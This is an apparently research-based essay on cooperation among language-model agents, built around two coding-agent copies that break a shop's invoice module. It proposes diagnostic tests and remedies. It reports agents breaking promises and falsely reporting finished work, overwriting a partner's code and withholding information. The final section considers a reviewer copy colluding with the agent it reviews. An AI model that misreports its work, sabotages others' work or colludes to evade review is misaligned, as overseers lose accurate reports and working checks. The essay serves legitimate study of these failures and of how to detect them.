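Kundu and colleagues count two agents built on language models as exact copies only if they have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. They think exact copies rarely encounter each other in practice.

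Superrational reasoning is especially hard to apply when copies have different roles. If one copy sells a car and another buys it, the payoff table has no diagonal of outcomes in which both act the same way, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the buyer to do the same as the seller. Fourny extends superrational reasoning to asymmetric games, but the resulting equilibrium doesn't always exist.

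Information can weaken the argument even when the roles match. If A has a record of B's last fifty choices and B claimed the prize every time, A's inclination to wait is poor evidence that B will wait now. Different histories can also make the copies behave differently. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated far less when it could see more past rounds, so the behavior of a copy with a short record would be poor evidence of how a copy with a long one will behave.

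Two copies may also share a policy that chooses at random. Lewis notes that one prisoner's choice can then be too weak a predictor of the other's for the puzzle to arise. If two copies each claim the prize with probability ½ and draw their random numbers independently, they will act differently half the time.

Small differences matter more in larger groups. Let *b* be the chance that each other agent would follow if one agent changed its policy. For *n* agents, Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind gives each agent at most *R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) less than the best shared policy would, where *R* is the difference between an agent's highest and lowest possible payoffs. If *R* is 3 and *b* is 0.95, the shortfall is at most 0.15 for a pair and about 1.1 for a group of ten.

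Whether a similarity score justifies cooperating also depends on what it measures. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kundu and colleagues used, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind once *b* exceeds 0.5. If the score is instead the chance that both agents take the same action, then by Lewis's calculation, cooperating is better only above 0.75. An agent that learns it is "60% similar" to another should therefore cooperate if the score is *b*, but defect if it is the chance of taking the same action.

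Shared weights are at best a rough guide to either number. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected to share their reasoning, not on whether they were the same model. Suppose Ana has told her restaurant assistant that tonight is her anniversary, and Ben has told his that any evening this week will do. The assistants may have identical weights, but only Ben's has a good reason to give up the last table.

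## Deciding whether a failure was miscoordination or conflict, and what to change

Suppose an online shop runs two instances of the same coding agent, A and B, on one codebase. One developer asks A for a module that prints invoices, and another asks B to make product search faster. Invoices and search both use a shared function that looks up prices. A tells B that invoices need a product label with every price, and B replies that it will keep the function working. An hour later, B rewrites the function to return a list of prices without labels. Search gets faster and B's tests pass, but the invoice module crashes.

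Three explanations fit this log:

- *Incompetence.* B meant to keep the labels and wrote faulty code, or it never worked out that the invoices depended on the function. Hammond and colleagues treat such failures separately from miscoordination and conflict, because the agents' objectives don't explain them.
- *Miscoordination.* Both instances wanted the whole shop to work. By "working", B meant that the function would return correct prices, and it expected A to adapt the invoices to the new format.
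- *Conflict.* B's reward counted only the search module. B knew what would happen to the invoices, but keeping the labels would have taken time from its own task.

B's broken promise doesn't by itself show conflict, because coding agents also break promises when they have no obvious reason to. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, gave pairs of agents compatible features to add to one codebase. They read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 32% of the failures to agents not doing what they had said they would. In one run, an agent announced which lines it would add and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code didn't contain them.

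Deleting another agent's work is ambiguous too, because a mistaken deletion can look like sabotage in a log. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied almost exactly the shop's situation, in which two programmers each give their own agent a separate request. When the agents took turns, the later one overwrote the earlier one's work in 15% of hand-offs if it saw only the current files, and in 30% if it also saw the edit history. Judging by the transcripts, the later agent often mistook the earlier edits for incorrect attempts at its own request and replaced them.

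### What each explanation predicts

The analyst can replay the episode many times with fresh instances and the same code, prompts and messages, changing one thing at a time. Writing down the game that each explanation implies helps the analyst predict the results.

Suppose the problem was miscoordination and either price format would work, since A could adapt the invoices. Each instance then gets 1 if both modules use the same format and 0 otherwise, as in the lane choice example.

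In the conflict case, suppose each instance can either hurry or work carefully, checking the other's module before changing shared code. The numbers below are the chances that each instance's own module works by the deadline.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| **A hurries** | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Taking care lowers an instance's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other's by 0.5. Each instance does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

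The tests below run roughly from the cheapest to the most intrusive.

| Test | If the cause is incompetence | If it is miscoordination | If it is conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check skill and grasp of the payoffs | One or both are poor | Both are good | Both are good |
| Ask each to rank the joint outcomes | Rankings may be erratic | Rankings match | Rankings differ over whose module works |
| Let them announce plans | Little change | Far fewer failures | Little change, and broken promises |
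| Give them a shared random signal | Little change | Far fewer failures | Little change |
| Pool the reward | Little change | Little change | Far fewer failures |
| Vary how much B's reward counts A's result | No consistent response | Little change | B becomes careful above a predictable share |
| Allow binding agreements | Little change | About as much help as announcing | Far fewer failures, even where announcing failed |

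The last column assumes that the conflict is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, an announcement or a shared coin can prevent a crash even though the drivers' interests differ. These two tests therefore show whether an instance would gain by going back on a plan, but the analyst still needs the rankings to know whether the interests are identical.

A few replays also provide little evidence. When Mediratta and colleagues told each of two agents that the other existed, joint successes rose from 8 to 13 out of 50 tasks, but the increase was not statistically significant.

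### Ruling out incompetence

The simplest way to check whether the agents lack skill is to give one instance both requests. Mediratta and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks where the two requests compete for the same code but a single design can satisfy both. One agent with both requests succeeded on 62% of these tasks, while two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, succeeded on 16%. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) builds in the same check by using only tasks that one agent can solve alone, so a pair's shortfall can't come from a lack of problem-solving ability.

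The next check is to run each instance's code without the other's. If B's search module fails its own tests, the analyst doesn't need to examine B's goals to explain the failure. When agents worked in parallel on the competing requests in experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, 58% of their failures occurred even though each agent's code passed alone, because no way of combining the two passed all the tests. When a single agent given both requests failed, the cause was nearly always code that didn't do what the tests required.

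The analyst should also ask each instance, in a separate conversation, what it would receive in each cell of the payoff table. An instance that gets this wrong may be hurrying because it has misread its reward. An instance that answers correctly may still not act on its answer. Malenfant found that models identified the action with the higher payoff and then chose the other.

Incompetence and miscoordination overlap when the skill the agents lack is coordination. Most of the agents that Mediratta and colleagues studied sent messages before they started editing, but about a third of all messages went unread, and recipients read only 21–23% of messages before making their first edit. Two such agents may still fail even if they share a goal and write excellent code. The choice of label matters little here, as long as the remedy makes the agents read their messages in time.

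### Tests that leave the reward alone

*Ranking the outcomes.* The list has to include the outcomes that would tempt a selfish instance. "Both modules work" is too vague if keeping the labels costs B a day. A better list would be:

1. both modules work, but search is a day late;
2. search is on time and the invoices are broken;
3. the invoices are on time and search is broken;
4. neither module works.

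Instances whose goal is the good of the whole shop should both rank the first outcome highest. If B's only goal is for search to be on time, it will prefer the second.

A stated ranking is weak evidence, since a model may give whatever answer suits the conversation. The analyst can get stronger evidence by giving B a real choice, such as letting it decide which of two finished versions of the shop goes live.

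As in the prize game, announcing plans should help only if the instances have no reason to mislead each other, for example when their only problem is the lack of a common format.

If the problem is coordination, announcements can have a very large effect. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot study of a four-player Stag Hunt in which each player could send one word. These messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% among four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups made up of two pairs of related models. The related models may have cooperated more without messages because they could predict one another more easily, which would help copies too.

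But a failed announcement test doesn't prove conflict. Mediratta and colleagues found that free messaging raised two Opus agents' success rate on the competing requests only from 16% to 20%. The agents usually discussed the right piece of code and often agreed on a design, but some runs then failed because each agent left the merging to the other or because both avoided the disputed code. Khatua and colleagues also found that messages reduced clashes between edits without raising success. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

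A successful announcement test doesn't prove common interest either. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of agents with selfish personalities cooperated more in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they could write to each other in ordinary language than when they used other channels. Pairs with mixed personalities cooperated less.

The analyst can find out how far to trust the test by first trying it on games where the answer is known. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) has a suitable design. Its four games all use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and differ only in which combination of actions earns which payoff. They are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) and Harmony, in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Each player writes a message before seeing the other's, and both see the messages before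 they act. If announcements help a given model as much in the Prisoner's Dilemma as in the Stag Hunt, the analyst can't use them to tell which kind of game its copies were playing in the shop.

With a *shared random signal*, both instances see the same coin toss, where heads means labels and tails means bare lists. Two instances that each pick a format at random will match half the time, but with the coin they can match every time. In the dilemma, the coin gives neither instance a reason to be careful.

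A coin toss is more useful to the analyst than a conversation because it gives the instances less information. A message from A might give B new information about the invoices or change how much weight B gives them. A coin toss can't do either, so if it prevents the failures, the instances probably lacked only a way to choose between acceptable plans. The test is useless if only one format would have worked.

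### Tests that change the reward

Pooling rewards makes B's reward the sum of both modules' results. Being careful subtracts 0.2 from that sum and adds 0.5, so B gains 0.3 by being careful whatever A does. In the coordination game, pooling only doubles the payoff for matching, and neither instance learns from it which format the other will use.

An analyst can seldom change the reward in a prompt without changing something else. Suppose the old prompt says "your score is the number of search tests that pass", and the new one says "your team's score is the number of search and invoice tests that pass". The new prompt changes the payoffs, but it also adds the word "team", which may make B more cooperative whatever the payoffs are. It also tells B that invoice tests exist, which B may not have known.

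One experiment by Mediratta and colleagues shows how hard such a result can be to interpret. They gave each agent its partner's request and told the two to communicate and solve both problems together. Success on the competing requests rose to 56%, compared with 20% for messaging alone, but the change had given the agents a joint goal as well as more information. In the other parallel conditions, each agent knew only its own programmer's request, so an agent that ignored its partner's needs was arguably doing as it was told. Mediratta and colleagues call the failures in those conditions coordination failures, which is reasonable for someone who wants both requests done. Under Hammond and colleagues' definitions, however, the label depends on what each agent was trying to achieve, which this comparison doesn't establish.

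To separate these effects, the analyst can write four prompts that all describe the invoice tests. In two of them B is scored on search alone, and in the other two it is scored on both modules. One prompt in each pair is plain, and the other calls A a teammate. If B is careful whenever the prompt mentions a teammate, the wording was responsible. If B is careful whenever the score covers both modules, the payoffs were responsible. It is also worth testing several paraphrases of each prompt, since Long and Teplica's effects of two to three points mostly vanished when they changed the wording and the procedure.

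Even a clear result from pooling can mislead. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built an environment where agents lose nothing by helping and are all instructed to help. Several capable models still withheld information, although they gained nothing by it, and small incentives to share made a large difference. The models' payoffs were not opposed, but an analyst who saw only that the incentive worked might conclude that they were.

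If pooling the score doesn't fix the failure, the instances may still have been in conflict. Adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't change the weights, and instance B may have learned in training to finish its own task quickly regardless of the scoring rule in the prompt.

*Varying one instance's share.* Suppose B's reward is its own result plus a fraction α of A's, while A's rule stays the same. Being careful then adds 0.5α to B's reward and subtracts 0.2, so it increases B's reward when α is above 0.4. At α = 0.3, B loses 0.05 by being careful, and at α = 0.5 it gains 0.05.

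This test gives a more exact prediction than pooling, and framing is less likely to produce the same result because the prompts can be identical except for one number. A general liking for teamwork might make B more careful at every share, but it wouldn't cause a sudden change near 0.4. The analyst should replace A with a scripted partner, as Malenfant did, so that B isn't also guessing how its copy will respond.

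If B behaves the same way at every share, that doesn't show that B and A had the same preferences in the original run. B may value A's result for its own sake if it is always careful, and it may not be following the stated reward at all if it always hurries.

*Binding agreements.* Suppose a contract makes any instance that hurries alone transfer 0.3 to the other. Hurrying against a careful partner now earns 0.6 instead of 0.9, less than the 0.7 for being careful. Being careful against a hurrying partner earns 0.5, more than the 0.4 for hurrying too. Contracts like this restored cooperation most in Tewolde and colleagues' dilemmas.

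A promise that fails without a penalty and holds with one suggests conflict, but how strongly depends on the kind of enforcement. If the shop installs a gate that rejects any change that breaks another module, the gate will stop an instance that simply forgot its promise as well as one that was tempted to break it. A penalty that arrives after the work is done has little effect on a forgetful instance and more on a tempted one, so it is better for diagnosis, even though the gate may be the better remedy.

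### Different conventions and private goals

Two sets of experiments show how these failures look when researchers control the cause.

Hammond and colleagues changed the agents' conventions in a driving study without giving them opposed interests. The agents failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 2 of 40 simulations with ordinary models and in 31 of 40 with the specially trained pair. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, people reviewed them, and a vision model described each road scene to both drivers.

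The ordinary models rarely failed, which suggests that the task was not too hard. Fine-tuning might still have damaged the fine-tuned models' driving in general. Pairing two copies trained on the same country's rules would test this. If they cleared the path, the clash of conventions would be the only plausible cause left.

A larger reward for clearing the road wouldn't have shown either model which side to choose. An announcement might have, but drivers who meet an ambulance have little time to negotiate, and Hammond and colleagues point out that agents meeting for the first time can't always declare their conventions. Agreeing on a convention beforehand is more dependable.

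*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the agents' goals. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated house, where two or more agents have access to different rooms, know different facts and can send only a few messages. In the cooperative half, all the agents share one goal. In the mixed-motive half, each agent also has a private goal that competes for its time and messages but doesn't directly oppose the shared one.

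Juneja and colleagues screened out impossible tasks by giving every agent all the private facts and excluding from the benchmark any task the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information, and an analyst could have mistaken many of the resulting failures for poor coordination.

In the cooperative tasks, agents usually failed because a fact never reached the partner who needed it. In the mixed-motive tasks, an agent also had to decide whether to share the fact. Some agents announced their private goals at once, which let their partners block them. Others pursued those goals so eagerly that they damaged the shared plan.

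These descriptions come from reading transcripts, including a manual audit of 40 failures. A late message can look the same in both kinds of task. In one audited run, an agent sent the number of the correct cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. The agent might have been careless or busy with something else. One could test this by removing its private goal, replaying the task and checking whether the message arrives sooner.

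The success rates cannot replace such a test. On the harder half of the benchmark, four of the seven models did better on mixed-motive tasks than on cooperative ones, and three did worse. All the rates were between 1.9% and 9.3%, so the differences may be mostly noise.

The analyst shouldn't rely on quizzing the agents, because an agent can correctly report that its partner lacks a fact and still not send it. On the benchmark's harder tasks, Gemini-Pro correctly answered 63.3% of questions about what information another agent had, but it completed only 6.7% of the tasks.

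### Matching the remedy to the cause

For the shop, the diagnoses lead to different changes:

| Cause | What the shop could change | What would probably not help |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Use a better model, add tests or give B a smaller task | A promise from B to be careful |
| Miscoordination | Fix the price format in writing, give the shared function one owner and make instances read messages before editing | A larger reward for a working shop |
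| Conflict | Score both instances on the whole shop, charge B for what it breaks or block changes that fail A's tests | A message channel or an agreed format on its own |

Some evidence supports the remedies in the middle row. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents see each other's requests, runs in which the agents gave the disputed code an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Khatua and colleagues found that edits clashed in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan and in 51.5% of those that didn't. The agents chose whether to plan or assign an owner, so easier runs may account for part of both differences. Making the agents take turns is a more direct intervention. With Opus, a single hand-off raised success on the competing requests from 16% to 54%, although taking turns would be slow with hundreds of agents.

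Yadav and colleagues matched the remedy to the cause of failure. They had a program handle one side of the agents' communication to distinguish models that couldn't cooperate well from models that could but didn't. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of the first group, while small incentives for sharing helped the second.

The remedies available for conflict depend on who controls the agents. If both developers work for the shop, it can pool the reward, though this gives a noisier training signal than separate scores would. If A belonged to a supplier, the shop couldn't rewrite A's objectives, and Hammond and colleagues doubt that such remedies will work among independent, self-interested developers. A contract or a gate on shared code would be more realistic, because neither company would have to change its agent's objectives.

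### What a wrong label costs

Suppose the instances are in the dilemma, but the shop wrongly diagnoses miscoordination, sets up a message channel and agrees on a price format. Each instance still does better by hurrying, so each module still has a 0.4 chance of working instead of 0.7. The channel could even make things worse for A. If B promises to be careful but then hurries, and A believes the promise and is careful, the chance that A's module works falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and B's rises to 0.9.

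Now suppose the instances only lack a common format, but the shop wrongly diagnoses conflict. If it doubles the reward for a working shop, two instances that guess independently will still choose different formats half the time. If it instead fines B for every breakage, B may stop touching shared code, which would keep the invoices safe, but the search function might never get faster.

Whether a failure was miscoordination or conflict also affects what the shop should expect from the next model. If Hammond and colleagues are right that miscoordination will ease as models become more capable while conflict may get worse, waiting for an upgrade is a reasonable way to deal with a missing convention but a bad way to deal with an incentive to hurry.

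Recent results give only limited support to the optimistic half of that forecast. Mediratta and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and software, including Claude Opus 4.8, and found a large gap between one agent and two on the competing requests with all of them. They chose tasks that require coordination, so their results don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary work. But the results suggest that coding skill can improve well before coordination skill does.

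A mistaken view of the copies' interests can also distort estimates of collusion. Suppose the shop adds a third instance, C, to review B's code. C is useless as a reviewer if it covers for B. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for making AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other.

If C cares about its own reward and earns it by finding flaws, it gains by reporting B. If the shop assumes that all copies have a common interest, it may give up a worthwhile safeguard because it expects C to always protect B.

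If the shop assumes that copies with separate rewards are rivals, it may trust C too much. Rivals can still benefit from cooperating in ways that harm others. Hammond and colleagues cite investigations of German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. B and C could be in a similar position if they regularly swap roles, since each would benefit from a lenient reviewer. Or they might have learned the same agent-neutral goal, which separate rewards in the prompt would not remove.

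The remedy for a conflict between A and B can create this problem. If the shop adds C to the reward pool and rewards all three instances for every change that goes live, C gains by approving bad code. The shop should therefore pool the rewards of the instances that build the software and score the reviewer separately. It can then test C by planting known flaws in code from B and in code from a different model, and comparing how many C reports in each.
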